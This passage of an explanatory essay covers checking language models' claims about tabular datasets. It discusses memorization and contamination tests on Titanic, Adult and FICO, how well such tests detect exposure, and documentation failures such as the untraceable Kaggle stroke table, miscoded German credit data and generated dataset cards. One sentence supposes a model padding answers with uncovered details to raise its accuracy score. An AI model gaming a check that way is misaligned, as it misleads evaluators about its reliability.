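| Shiva Borzooei and Aidin Tarokhian created the dataset | Lists both as creators | Supported |
| They donated it to UCI in 2022 | 30 October 2023 | Contradicted |
| The data come from hospital records | No information | Not covered |
| The sample consists of consecutive patients | No information | Not covered |
| Every patient had at least ten years of follow-up | At least 10 years | Supported |
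| A university grant paid for the work | No funding | Contradicted |
| The licence is CC BY 4.0 | CC BY 4.0 | Supported |

The page covers five of the seven claims, and three of those five are right, so accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. The two claims marked "not covered" should not count as false. If they did, accuracy would fall to 3/7, or 43%, only because UCI's page is short. The same answer would then score higher if a fuller datasheet confirmed the two claims.

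A claim that no document covers should not count as true, however plausible it is. Data on cancer patients very probably come from hospital records, but the check is meant to verify plausible claims, not accept them. Counting uncovered claims as true could also let a model improve its score by padding its answer with details that no document mentions. The checker should report the number of uncovered claims separately and, if they matter to her, look for another source. UCI's page names an introductory paper in the journal *Head and Neck*, the obvious place to look for the sampling method. If the paper answers the question, she adds the answer to the record and changes the verdict.

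A claim marked "contradicted" conflicts with the record but may still be true. On UCI's page, the answer to whether the data might be sensitive is "No", though each row holds one patient's medical details. If a model's output describes the data as sensitive, it contradicts the page but is arguably right, so the checker should read the contradicted claims herself before reporting them as errors.

If a model says it doesn't know who created the dataset, the reply contains no claim to mark. The checker should record the question as unanswered, separately from a wrong name, because a percentage of correct answers would not distinguish the two.

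Some supported claims are stronger evidence of exposure than others, just as some column names are. Adult has the same CC BY 4.0 licence at UCI, so a model could guess the thyroid table's licence from the name of the archive alone. The names of the two creators are much harder to guess.

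## What a right answer shows about the model's exposure to the data

A model can list a dataset's columns correctly without having been trained on its rows. People tend to conclude from a correct list that the developer trained the model on the data, and that any test score on that dataset is therefore suspect. That conclusion assumes that the model learned the headings rather than guessed them, that the text it learned them from also contained the rows, and that the model retained enough of the rows to affect its score. Oddly spelled headings and control datasets can help rule out guessing. The other two assumptions are often false, and questions about metadata cannot test them.

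A model can recall a dataset's headings but few of its rows. For the FICO credit data, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both supplied the 23 missing headings, which could not have been luck. When Bordt and colleagues then showed the models several consecutive rows of the file and asked for the next one, GPT-3.5 got one row right in 250 attempts and GPT-4 got two.

Even those few successes are probably not evidence that the model saw the data. In their follow-up paper, Bordt and colleagues show a run in which GPT-4 completed one FICO row correctly, but every value in that row is −9. The file has many rows identical to it, so a model can produce one without having memorized the data.

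### Headings without rows

Column names appear in many texts that contain no data, such as research papers, tutorials, codebooks and code that selects columns by name. Researchers have written about the FICO dataset since the competition, and the headings probably reached the web that way even though the file is restricted. The paper by Bordt and colleagues lists all 24 headings in an appendix. A model trained on research papers from after March 2024 could reproduce every FICO heading from that page alone.

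A model can list a feature's permitted values correctly without having seen the data, since documentation may include them, as UCI's page does for the fourteen occupations in the Adult dataset. A right answer about provenance is even weaker evidence that the model saw the data, because a model can usually learn provenance only from a document.

The more thorough a dataset's published codebook, the better a model can answer questions about the dataset without having seen its rows. Right answers about a well-documented dataset are therefore weaker evidence of exposure to the rows.

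### Knowledge, learning and memorization

Bordt and colleagues separate three things that a model may have taken from a dataset:

- Knowledge covers facts about the dataset, such as who collected it and when, the names of its features, their permitted values, and even the character that separates entries in the csv file.
- Learning is the ability to do tasks that depend on how the features vary together, such as predicting one value in a row from the others.
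- Memorization means knowing more about particular rows than anyone could find out by drawing new rows from the same population.

In the Adult dataset, a model shows knowledge if it can list the occupations, learning if it can tell that a married manager with a master's degree probably earns more than $50,000, and memorization if it can state that the first person in the file has an fnlwgt of 77516. The fnlwgt column is a good test of memorization because its values are nearly unique and have little to do with the rest of the row.

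A model can learn a lot about a dataset without memorizing its rows. Bordt and colleagues had GPT-3.5 generate 1,000 rows of Adult from the dataset's name and headings. None was an exact copy of a real row, but on average each shared 13.3 of its 15 values with the closest real one. This overlap doesn't show memorization, because the people in Adult are alike in most respects, and a typical real row shares 12.7 values with its nearest neighbour.

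Learning doesn't prove exposure either. A model may complete a row sensibly because it has seen similar datasets, or because it is good at prediction in general. Bordt and colleagues think it unlikely that a model could do this for every column of a table it had never seen, because most tables contain a few odd columns. On FICO, the models completed some columns well but did significantly worse on others than random draws from the column. The correlations between columns in their generated rows also didn't match the real ones. The models had apparently picked up little about FICO beyond its headings and the format of its entries.

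Bordt and colleagues count all three as contamination. This is broader than the usual meaning, and it makes the FICO result sound worse than it is.

### Four tests for rows

To find out whether a model has memorized rows, Bordt and colleagues devised four tests, all of which use the dataset's csv file:

1. The header test gives the model the first few rows of the file, breaking off partway through a row, and asks it to continue. It passes if it reproduces at least the next row exactly.
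2. The row completion test does the same from a random place in the file and asks for one row.
3. The feature completion test shows a random row with one value hidden and asks for that value. The hidden column has to be almost unique, like fnlwgt or a passenger's name.
4. The first token test uses the same prompts as row completion but scores only the first token of the answer. If the rows are in random order, a model that hasn't seen them cannot beat the strategy of always giving the most common first token.

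These are the results for the two models:

| Dataset | First rows | Random rows, GPT-3.5 | Random rows, GPT-4 | Hidden value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | Recalled | 194 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 236 of 250 (name) |
| Iris | Recalled | 35 of 136 | 125 of 136 | No suitable column |
| Wine | Recalled | 16 of 164 | 84 of 164 | 131 of 178 (malic acid) |
| OpenML Diabetes | Recalled | 18 of 250 | 79 of 250 | 243 of 250 (pedigree function) |
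| Adult | Recalled | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 (fnlwgt) |
| California Housing | Recalled | 0 of 250 | 0 of 250 | 1 of 250 (median income) |
| FICO | Not recalled | 1 of 250 | 2 of 250 | 14 of 250 (age of oldest account) |

A metadata check gives the same result for Titanic and Adult, but GPT-4 could reproduce 89% of randomly chosen Titanic rows, including ticket numbers and fares, and none of the randomly chosen Adult rows. In the first token test on Adult, it was right 27% of the time, compared with 26% for always guessing the most common token.

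Given the first few rows of Adult's file, GPT-4 returned the next seven without an error, including every fnlwgt value. Bordt and colleagues suggest this is because people who analyze data in Python often start with the command head(), which prints the first rows of a table, and then publish the notebook. A web search tends to find the first rows of a well-known dataset but not random ones, so the header test has a milder version of the problem with column names. A model could pass it if its training data included a tutorial but not the other 32,000 rows.

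Many rows in Iris are nearly identical, so a model can complete some of them by chance. In the FICO file, 5.6% of the rows are duplicates, so a random 250 rows would include about 14 duplicates, and GPT-4 got 14 hidden values right. If most of the duplicates are strings of −9, GPT-4 could have copied the answer from the rest of the row, though Bordt and colleagues don't analyze these 14 cases. They judge each result by hand and argue that completing even a few rows of the diabetes data would be strong evidence of exposure, because those rows hold several measurements that nobody could predict.

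The diabetes data also show that one test can miss memorization that another detects. GPT-4 reproduced only 79 of 250 rows when it saw the rows before them, but it supplied the hidden pedigree value for 243 of 250 when it saw the rest of the same row. It had evidently memorized most of the table but could not reliably recite it in order. According to Bordt and colleagues, passing a test is strong evidence that a model has memorized at least part of a dataset, but nobody knows how often the tests miss a memorized dataset.

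Open models showed less memorization. Bordt and colleagues ran the header and row completion tests on five of them, from OLMo 7B to Llama 3.1 405B. Most could continue the first rows of the popular datasets, but Iris was usually the only one they could continue from random rows. The later version of GPT-4 that had learned the names and values of Spaceship Titanic passed none of that dataset's row tests.

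### Whether exposure changed the score

Memorized rows matter to a researcher if they raise the model's score, as they did for GPT-4 on Titanic. Bordt and colleagues first altered individual digits in the data, shifting each number by about 1%, and replaced names and identifiers. Then they also renamed the columns (for example, "BMI" became "Body mass index"), rounded the numbers and removed the dataset's name from the prompt. Conventional prediction methods did about equally well on all versions.

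GPT-4's accuracy on each version was as follows:

| Dataset | Original | Digits altered | Also renamed and rounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 96% | 82% | 80% |
| Iris | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| Wine | 96% | 95% | 87% |
| Adult | 81% | 81% | 79% |
| OpenML Diabetes | 74% | 73% | 73% |
| FICO | 67% | 67% | 68% |

The models had memorized the first five datasets at least in part, and their accuracy on these dropped by about 6 percentage points on average. Titanic accounts for half of that drop. Accuracy did not drop on FICO, which the models had not memorized.

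The drop also changes how GPT-4 compares with logistic regression, an older statistical method. GPT-4 beat logistic regression on three of the five memorized datasets with the original data, but on only one with the renamed and rounded data, and that margin was within the standard error. Bordt and colleagues write that without controlling for memorization they might have concluded that GPT-4 frequently outperforms traditional methods.

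The size of the drop doesn't follow directly from the amount memorized. GPT-4 knew nearly all the pedigree values in the diabetes data, but it predicted the diagnosis no better than logistic regression and lost only one point when the data changed. On Adult it lost two points, and each figure has a standard error of about one. A researcher who found that GPT-4 could name Adult's columns would be right to run this experiment, but she would have found little sign that her score was inflated, and no sign of it on FICO.

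### The challenge from multiple-choice tests

Silvestri and colleagues object that tests of verbatim recall are too coarse. On Iris, Qwen-32B completed 182 of 250 rows correctly and Llama-8B completed five, but the method sets no threshold for contamination. They argue that an easier test would reveal exposure that these tests miss.

Their test uses questions with five options. In half of them, the model is given a real row with some columns hidden (about a fifth by default) and has to choose the set of values that completes it. In the other half, it is given five complete rows and has to pick the one that is in the dataset. The questions favour rows with unusual combinations of values, which are harder to guess, and never hide the column the dataset is used to predict. Random guessing should be right 20% of the time.

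There are 400 such questions for each of four variants of a table:

- The real variant is the original data, and the prompt names the dataset.
- The resampled variant draws the entries of each column at random from that column. Every column keeps its usual mix of values, but the rows no longer describe anyone.
- The swapped variant exchanges the values within each column according to a fixed rule, so that every "Private" might become "State-gov" and high numbers become low ones.
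- The coded variant replaces the headings with f1, f2 and so on, replaces categories with codes such as c0, and omits the dataset's name.

Silvestri and colleagues compared each model with random choice, using a paired test on answers to the same questions, and counted a dataset as contaminated if a model did significantly better on the real variant. They also compared the models with two simple methods that use only how common each value is in its column. One always chooses the option with the most common values, and the other chooses at random but is more likely to pick options with more common values.

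They tested six open models, the largest being Llama-70B, on eight public datasets and found contamination in four. All six models showed it on Titanic and Adult, five on a table of credit card customers, and four on Iris. None showed it on the Pima diabetes data or on tables about blood donors, mushrooms and gamma rays. The row tests had found almost nothing in the same models on Adult and Titanic.

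For Adult, the share of correct answers to the questions with hidden values was:

| Variant | Lowest of the six models | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 44% | 72% |
| Resampled | 32% | 57% |
| Swapped | 15% | 23% |
| Coded | 12% | 25% |

Accuracy on the resampled rows stays well above chance, so part of the models' advantage came from knowing which values are common in Adult. The advantage disappears when the values are swapped or coded. The first version of the paper, from 2025, tied the whole effect to such cues, reporting contamination only for datasets with meaningful column names or readable categories and near-random accuracy without them. The revised 2026 version claims only that the signal depends at least in part on the original meanings.

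The credit card table in the revised version is a clear exception to the earlier claim. When codes replaced its headings and categories, all six models still did significantly better than chance, getting between 36% and 68% correct, and four of them did better than on the real table. Memory probably doesn't explain this, since the prompt no longer named the dataset. The table records each customer's bills and payments over six months, so a model may be able to infer a hidden bill from the others. If so, some of the success on the real table could also come from inference.

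Some of the questions on Adult have a similar weakness. In one printed example, a married man with a professional degree works 67 hours a week and earns more than $50,000, and his age, occupation and capital loss are missing. Three of the options have him working in farming or fishing, one in clerical work and one in a professional specialty. Somebody who had never heard of Adult would choose the professional specialty. Swapping or coding the values stops the models from using common sense as well as any memory of the rows, so the fall in accuracy cannot show which of the two they relied on.

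In another example, the model has to find the real row among five that all describe an 81-year-old widowed woman with a bachelor's degree. Adult has a second column that encodes education as a number, and the code for a bachelor's degree is 13. Only one of the five rows has 13 in that column. A model could answer correctly if it knew this code, which is metadata and appears in the first line of the file.

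In the results that Silvestri and colleagues list, no model was significantly better on Adult than methods that use only the frequency of each value, whereas several models beat those methods on Titanic and Iris. The finding for Adult is therefore good evidence that open models know a lot about the table, more than the row tests detect. This knowledge looks more like what Bordt and colleagues call learning than memorization, and some of it may come from general knowledge of American workers.

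The multiple-choice test is not always the more sensitive one either. It found no sign that Llama-70B had seen the Pima diabetes data, while Bordt and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B could continue the first rows of the same dataset. A test that favours unusual rows from the whole table can easily miss a model that can reproduce only the first rows. The results also depend on how many values are hidden. When Silvestri and colleagues hid half of the columns instead of a fifth, Qwen-7B's accuracy on the credit card table fell from 52% to 20%, which is exactly chance.

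Silvestri and colleagues argue that contamination is a problem even if it doesn't raise scores, because a benchmark result is only interpretable if the model has not seen the test data. That is reasonable for a leaderboard, where readers assume the model has not seen the data. Someone choosing a model for a task also needs to know how much contamination raises scores. The paper does not measure this, so the experiments with altered data are more useful here.

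### Why a wrong or missing answer proves little

A model may fail to name a dataset's columns because the prompt was poor, as GPT-4 did at first with FICO, or because its training copy used different column names. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* searched the training data of Tabula-8B, a version of Llama 3 trained further on about four million tables, for a benchmark table about women's employment. The training data contained all 753 rows, with the answers, but the benchmark's kids618 and nwifeinc columns were named k618 and inc. Tabula-8B scored 99.6% on this table. A checker comparing the model's column names with the benchmark's file could have marked the model wrong for giving names it had learned from the training copy.

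The training data may also lack the link between a dataset's name and its contents. Fu, Uzuner and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?*, reviewed 50 papers on detecting contamination and noted that prompts built on metadata give false negatives when training does not preserve this link. If a developer's software strips out file names and headings, the model may be trained on every row of a table without learning the table's name.

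Models also forget data they were trained on. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) added benchmark questions to models' training data in controlled experiments and found that further training on other text could remove the effect completely. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks and found that the benefit grew with the number of copies and faded as training went on, though with 144 copies it was still detectable after a long stretch of further training.

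A model can memorize an answer from a single copy if little training follows. *Hubble* (2025) trained models on 100 billion tokens of text with test questions deliberately mixed in, and accuracy on three benchmarks rose for questions that occurred only once. The models mostly did no better on other questions from the same benchmarks, so they had memorized answers without learning the task. Commercial models train on far more text, so they have more opportunity to forget a table that appeared once or twice.

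These experiments used benchmark questions, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* warns that random strings and other unique information may behave differently. An fnlwgt value or a misspelled heading is more like a random string than a benchmark question, so it is unknown how quickly a model would forget it.

A dataset can be absent from the training data while its answers are present. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* examined one benchmark where the task is to give the day of the week of a workout, and the table includes the date. The search found none of the benchmark's rows, but it found one of the dates together with its weekday in 844 records from unrelated tables. A model could get such questions right from memory, so correctly concluding that it had never seen the dataset would not make its score sound.

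Searching the training data avoids many of these problems, but it is seldom possible. Fu and colleagues found that none of the developers of the ten leading models on a public leaderboard in October 2024 had disclosed their full training data. Even when the data are open, searching for particular names and values can show that a table is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

The researcher is therefore left with the model's answers, and the pattern of those answers supports different conclusions:

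| What the model can produce | Example | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names and values only | GPT-4 on FICO | The training data included a description of the dataset, if the names are hard to guess | Whether they included any rows; on FICO, altering the data did not lower the score |
| Names and the first rows | GPT-4 on Adult | The training data included at least a printed extract, perhaps from a tutorial | Whether the model saw the remaining rows, and whether they affect its score |
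| Random rows | GPT-4 on Titanic | The training data included most or all of the file, probably many times; scores on the original rows are unreliable | How much the score is inflated, which needs a test on altered or new data |
| Nothing | GPT-4 on Pneumonia | Weak evidence that the model has not seen the dataset, stronger if the same prompts work on other datasets | Exposure under other headings, exposure that the model has forgotten, and answers learned from other tables |

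## Where the documentation fails

Any conclusion drawn from a model's answers depends on the reference record used to check them. A checker can correct many mistakes in that record by looking at the data file, but has to rely on someone's written account for provenance and the meaning of codes. That account may be missing, wrong or written by a language model.

### Data that nobody can trace

The Stroke Prediction Dataset is a table on Kaggle, a Google-owned site where users share datasets and compete to build prediction models. *Description of Stroke Prediction*, a copy of the Kaggle page's text, works well as a codebook. It lists twelve columns and gives the permitted values of those that hold text, such as "formerly smoked", "never smoked", "smokes" and "Unknown" for smoking_status. A checker could use it to confirm almost anything a model stated about the columns. However, it omits the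 unit of the glucose readings, and a checker would need the data file to tell whether the odd work type "Govt_jov" is in the data or is a typo in the description.

The text names no hospital, country or year. Two other copies, *Stroke Data* and Hassan's re-upload in *Stroke Prediction Dataset*, include a line that gives the origin as "(Confidential Source)" and restricts the data to educational use. The line probably comes from the Kaggle page, which *Stroke Data* credits.

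Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined this table and a Kaggle table on diabetes. The diabetes table is evidently not the Pima data, whose owner and donor are on record. They applied nine data provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a reporting checklist for studies that build models to predict a patient's diagnosis or outcome. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), a news release from Queensland University of Technology, where the lead researcher works. Neither came with any information on when, where, why or how the data were collected.

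The data files themselves also give reason for doubt. Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*, an article from a news site that covers withdrawn research, describes thousands of duplicated patient observations and very few missing values, which is unlikely in real medical records. A checker can look for the same signs, dropping the id column before counting duplicates because its unique numbers make every row different. Duplicates alone are weak evidence of fabrication, since Adult has 52 and its origin is well documented. A program can also generate a file with none of these signs. Gibson and colleagues conclude only that nobody could verify that the data were authentic.

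Some papers that used the stroke table do name a source. Two name clinics in Bangladesh, and others name clinical volunteers, electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey & Company, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" such as the World Health Organization. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, told Retraction Watch that most of these papers were "clearly lying", because they gave different sources for the same data.

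These false accounts are worse for a checker than no account at all. Suppose a model attributes the stroke data to clinics in Bangladesh. The Kaggle text does not cover the claim, so she looks for another source, as she normally should, and finds published papers that contain the same claim, but the model may well have learned it from them. A paper should therefore count as a source on a dataset's origin only if its authors collected the data or cite somebody who did.

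Copies cause similar trouble, because each one can have its own author and identifier. Hassan's 2023 copy has a DOI on IEEE DataPort, a data repository for engineers. *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026), on the repository Mendeley Data, has another DOI and lists a textile engineering institute as the institution. Its description is clearly a copy, since it matches Hassan's almost word for word, including the misspellings "relavant" and "Govt_jov", but it omits the line about a confidential source.

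It is much less clear whether the data are a copy. The Mendeley entry gives 22,419 records. *Assessing the Impact of Data Source Heterogeneity* (Shaabeth and Lafta, 2026) reports 5,110 in the Kaggle table, of which 4.87% are stroke cases. People often balance such a table by repeating the rarer cases, but that would produce only about 9,700 rows. The Mendeley file may contain the Kaggle patients along with others, or a different set of patients. Another Mendeley entry, *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset*, holds records generated with OpenAI's GPT-4o to imitate the Kaggle table.

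| Dataset | Records | Stated origin |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle's stroke table | 5,110 | "Confidential Source" |
| Hassan's copy | Not given | "Confidential Source" |
| *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* | 22,419 | None |
| *Synthetic Stroke Prediction Dataset* | 50,000 | Generated with GPT-4o |

All four copies have twelve columns, so a reader cannot tell them apart by counting columns. A DOI identifies one copy, but it is not evidence of where the rows came from.

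### How the stroke and diabetes tables spread

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that built prediction models from the two tables. Three of the models had evidence of use in clinical practice, and a medical device patent cites one. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* (2026) adds that developers had built eleven more models into computer or phone tools, and that two stroke calculators were still online. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke papers and 80% of the diabetes papers. According to one paper, a hospital in Indonesia would use its model.

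The studies also appear in 86 review articles, which Barnett describes as "a kind of laundering effect" because few readers of a review go back to the original data. A language model's training data probably has the same problem, since texts that treat the stroke table as patient records are likely to outnumber texts that question it. When critics challenged one paper, its corresponding author replied by citing 25 other articles that had used the same dataset. A preprint from July 2026 justified using the stroke table because more than 100 research articles had already used it. It took that figure from Barnett's work, which had counted the articles in order to criticize them.

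Journals had retracted seven articles by 10 July 2026. Kaggle did not remove the stroke table. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to report where data come from and that neither table broke its terms of service.

Kaggle did remove a different stroke dataset, made up of face photographs. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that the photographs were supposed to show stroke patients, but many showed people with Bell's palsy, a facial paralysis with a different cause, and some showed film stars. Barnett complained that the dataset was scientifically worthless, to no effect. He then matched four of the photographs to a paper in a Canadian dental journal, the journal complained to Kaggle, and the dataset was gone by July. Its page now shows an error message that doesn't explain the removal.

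A dataset's presence on a hosting site isn't evidence that anyone has examined it, and a dataset may be removed for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A checker should save a dated copy of every page she relies on. When *Scientific Reports* retracted a paper based on the photographs, one reason in the notice was that the dataset "can no longer be verified through its original source".

Nobody yet knows how common such cases are. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) describes another, in which more than 90 papers used photographs of children that a developer had gathered from websites about autism. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the ones it chose were unusual.

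For a dataset like the stroke table, the record should give the origin as "untraceable". This is stronger than "not covered" because it means somebody searched beyond the main document and found nothing reliable. In an accuracy check, the best answer is then that the origin is undocumented, and a model that names a hospital has made an unsupported claim, even if a paper agrees with it. An exposure check can still use the page's line about the origin, because a model that answers "confidential source" without help has probably seen some copy of the page.

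### Documents that give the wrong meaning

A wrong code table is harder to notice than an untraceable source, because the document can look complete and checking it against the data file won't reveal the error.

UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Statlog (German Credit Data)* (1994) describes 1,000 bank customers, whom the data classify as good or bad credit risks. One version of the file holds codes such as A92 in place of words, so readers need the page to interpret them. The ninth attribute combines marital status and sex:

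| Code | Meaning on the 1994 page |
|---|---|
| A91 | Male, divorced or separated |
| A92 | Female, divorced, separated or married |
| A93 | Male, single |
| A94 | Male, married or widowed |
| A95 | Female, single |

According to this table, each code indicates the customer's sex. A 2019 report by Grömping showed that this and other codings were wrong. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), the page for the corrected data, explains that code 2 covers both single men and women who are not single. Nobody can therefore recover a customer's sex from the variable. Code 2 evidently corresponds to A92, which the older page uses only for women.

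Suppose a checker asks a model what A92 means, and it replies "female: divorced, separated or married". The reply matches the 1994 page exactly, and the checker can't find the error in the file, which contains only the code. The reply and the page are both wrong, and the model probably learned the mistake from that page or a copy of it. If another model gave the corrected meaning, that A92 covers single men as well as some women, a checker who had only the older page would mark the better answer as contradicted.

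Other statements about the German data could fail in the same way. The 1994 page lists "Credit amount" as a whole number, but according to the corrected page, the amounts have been through an unknown monotonic transformation, which preserves their order but changes the figures. A model could therefore give the exact mean of the column and still be wrong about how much people borrowed. In the file, 300 of the 1,000 credits are bad risks, but whoever drew the sample deliberately included a far higher share of bad credits than the bank really had, so "30% of the bank's loans went bad" is false.

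Fabris and colleagues report that many studies of algorithmic fairness, which test whether a program treats groups such as men and women equally, extracted sex from this variable and based their comparisons on it, some of them years after the correction. They call such problems "documentation debt" because the original writers' mistakes cause problems for later users. UCI hosts the corrected dataset as a separate entry, and the page for the older one still lists the wrong codes, so a checker who searches for "German credit" can easily find the wrong page.

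Researchers can also introduce a wrong meaning when they combine datasets. Shaabeth and Lafta compared stroke prediction models on three tables, one of them from the Framingham Heart Study. They renamed that table's TenYearCHD column, which records the ten-year risk of coronary heart disease, to "stroke" to match the other two tables, arguing that the two diseases share risk factors. Their summary then gives a "stroke percentage" of 15.19% for Framingham. A language model that repeats this figure agrees with a table in a peer-reviewed paper from June 2026, even though the figure describes coronary heart disease. The paper explains the renaming in its text, so a checker who reads beyond the table will notice.

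Before scoring any question about meaning, a checker should search for a later release of the dataset and for papers that report errors in it. For the German data, that search leads to the correction within minutes. She should also read the document for signs of doubt, such as the 1994 page's entry for code A47, "(vacation - does not exist?)".

A second document helps only if its author learned the facts independently of the first. For example, the corrected German data draw on a copy that LMU Munich published in 2010 and on several German-language sources. If no independent document exists, the recorded meaning stays marked "Document only", and the checker should report a model's match with it as agreement with the document, not as a correct answer.

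### Missing and thin answers

Documentation more often fails because little was written. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) collected all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023 and analyzed 7,433 dataset cards, which covered fewer than a third of the datasets. Most of the others probably had no card worth analyzing.

Where cards existed, their writers usually followed the site's template. Of the section titles in the 7,433 cards, 84% exactly matched one of 27 titles that the Hugging Face community suggests. Programs can therefore search the cards easily, but a program that only counts sections would not distinguish a "Dataset Creation" section with a full account of the sampling from one with a single vague sentence.

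Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) collected newer evidence for *AdaQE-CG* in August 2025. They had Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sort the text of 6,481 dataset cards and 123,013 model cards into standard fields and rate its confidence in each field from 0.25 to 1. From these ratings they calculated a completeness score for each card. They included only datasets and models that link to a scientific paper, so their sample is probably better documented than the site as a whole.

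Dataset cards were considerably more complete than model cards, but both had serious gaps in the fields on responsible AI, such as bias and risk. Cards for common language tasks were somewhat more complete than others, with rank correlations of about 0.2 between task and completeness score. Cards for datasets labeled by crowd workers were less complete, with a correlation of −0.384. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues suggest that coordination is difficult when no central team oversees the labeling. These gaps can make provenance harder to check, because the provenance of crowd-labeled data includes who assigned the labels and under what instructions.

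More popular datasets also had more complete cards, although the relationship was weaker than for models. A language model has probably learned about a popular dataset from the many tutorials and papers that mention it. It is more likely to guess about an obscure dataset, and the checker then has less documentation to compare the guess with.

Conference rules have improved documentation less than one might expect. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the rules of the main conferences in machine learning and related fields. NeurIPS had the strictest requirements, which it had gradually tightened since 2021. ICML and ICLR, the other two large machine-learning conferences, required no datasheet or checklist for datasets, and the leading computer vision conferences did not appear to promote them. The paper argues that even where rules exist, authors may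 supply vague metadata, and reviewers often lack the time or guidance to judge it. It also says that dataset users seldom consult datasheets.

A sparse document distorts the score, even if the checker correctly marks the claims missing from the document as not covered. Suppose a model makes ten claims about provenance, and a card covers only three, all of which are right. The score is 100%, but a model that is right half the time would also score 100% on three claims in one trial out of eight. The covered claims are also likely to be the easy ones, such as the name of the hosting site, because card writers fill in the easy fields first.

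Before putting any questions to the model, the checker should count how many she can answer from the documentation. If she can answer few and the paper that introduced the dataset doesn't help, she can ask the dataset's creators and record their reply with its date. She should drop any question that remains unanswered, unless she is testing whether the model responds that it doesn't know.

### Cards that a language model wrote

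One response to thin documentation is to have a language model complete it, which can replace a visible gap with a plausible guess.

AdaQE-CG, the system that Zhang, Sattari and colleagues built, shows how such a guess gets into a card. It works in two stages:

1. It splits the dataset's paper into sections, adds the metadata from Hugging Face, and has a language model search this text for an answer to each field of the card. After each round the model rewrites its question to target what is still missing, and it stops when another round adds little.
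2. If a field is still empty, the system finds similar datasets in a pool of well-completed, popular cards. It then writes an answer from what those cards contain.

Text from the first stage is based on the paper, although the model may misread it, while text from the second stage describes other datasets. If a paper on a set of film reviews does not mention who labeled them, and the most similar cards mention crowd workers, the new card may well list crowd workers as the labelers. A language model without access to the paper would probably give the same answer, because crowd workers are the usual choice. Its answer would then match the card even though nobody had established who labeled the reviews.

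Zhang, Sattari and colleagues intend the system to track where its information came from. If a published card shows which fields came from similar datasets, a checker can leave those fields out of the record and use the rest with normal care.

Six trained annotators prepared the 600 dataset cards and 600 model cards used to evaluate AdaQE-CG, a system that generates such cards. The evaluation covered faithfulness, relevance, accuracy, consistency and usefulness. When a language model judged the results, AdaQE-CG's dataset cards scored higher than the human-written ones, and its model cards came close to human quality. When people judged them, the system consistently came second among the methods compared.

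These results don't make a generated card a good reference. A full card can easily seem more useful than a human-written one with several blanks, but a reader could take a wrong entry as confirmation of a false claim, which can't happen with a blank. The annotators also worked from a structured card that Gemini had produced, along with the original page and the paper, so their versions were not entirely independent of a language model. They agreed less about dataset cards than about model cards (0.806 against 0.939 on a measure of similar meaning), which suggests that facts about a dataset are harder to establish.

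The clearest figure for factual errors is that 54% of generated cards were correct throughout. It comes from the test of a tool that documents models, so it should not be used as an error rate for dataset cards. A project's files usually contain much of what a model card needs, such as the code and the settings, whereas facts about how people collected a dataset may not be in any file. Generated dataset cards could therefore be less accurate, but the figure doesn't show whether they are. The evidence that documentation has worsened over time also concerns models. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues cite an analysis of two million models on Hugging Face, in which documentation quality fell as cards became more templated and automatic.

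A language model can also write the data, as GPT-4o did for the synthetic stroke table. The file is a good reference for its own headings and values, and the dataset's page describes how the table was made. But if GPT-4o produces rows that resemble the table, that may be because it generated the table rather than because it saw the table in training.

Detecting a machine-written card is harder, since its writer may not disclose it. Several checks help:

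- The card is a README file in the dataset's repository, and the repository's history shows when each passage appeared. Text older than the model under test cannot have come from it, though it may have come from an earlier model that learned from similar sources.
- Each important claim should lead to a paper, a file or a person. A precise claim that appears nowhere else, such as the number of annotators, needs confirmation from the creators.
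- The checker can give the model only the dataset's title and ask it to write a card. If its card shares unsupported details with the published one, she should suspect that the published card began the same way.

A match between a model's answer and a dataset's published card proves little by itself, because the model may have read the card in training. If a generated card contains an error and later models train on it, a model's answer will match the card even though both are wrong, and a second model from another developer may give the same wrong answer.

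### An account without test results

One criticism by Winata and colleagues applies even to a complete and honest datasheet. They object that the questions are open-ended and have no scoring criteria, so a datasheet describes a dataset without measuring its quality. They find conference checklists no better, because an answer of "yes", "no" or "N/A" cannot express, for instance, that people labeled part of a dataset with help from a language model.

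Winata and colleagues propose an alternative, DataRubrics, which rates a dataset on ten dimensions, including sources, annotators, quality assurance and reproducibility. They want scores that let reviewers compare datasets quickly, and they present the rubric as a guide for expert judgment rather than a replacement for it. People applied it to 100 papers submitted to NeurIPS, and a language model applied it to papers from a range of conferences.

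Gebru and colleagues never offered the datasheet as a certificate of quality, though the criticism is fair if somebody treats it as one. Winata and colleagues acknowledge that its purpose was to make creators reflect on their work. An open question serves that purpose better than a score, since a creator who has to describe how she found her participants may notice a problem that a rating would hide. Her answer also gives a checker claims to compare with a model's, which a rating of 4 out of 5 for quality assurance does not.

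A rubric would have caught one of the failures described here and probably missed another. The stroke table would score badly on any question about its source. The German credit page lists codes for every attribute, so it might have scored well for 25 years. A rating based on a paper or a card measures how thoroughly the data is described, so a false description can still score well.

The manufacturer usually writes an electronic component's datasheet, but a buyer with the right instrument can repeat the measurements it reports. She can check a resistor's value in a minute. Someone using a dataset can repeat only the measurements that depend on the file, such as the number of rows or the range of ages. She cannot interview the people in Adult again, or ask a bank's customers from the 1970s whether they were married. For such facts, the datasheet is the dataset creator's account, and usually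 nobody has audited it.

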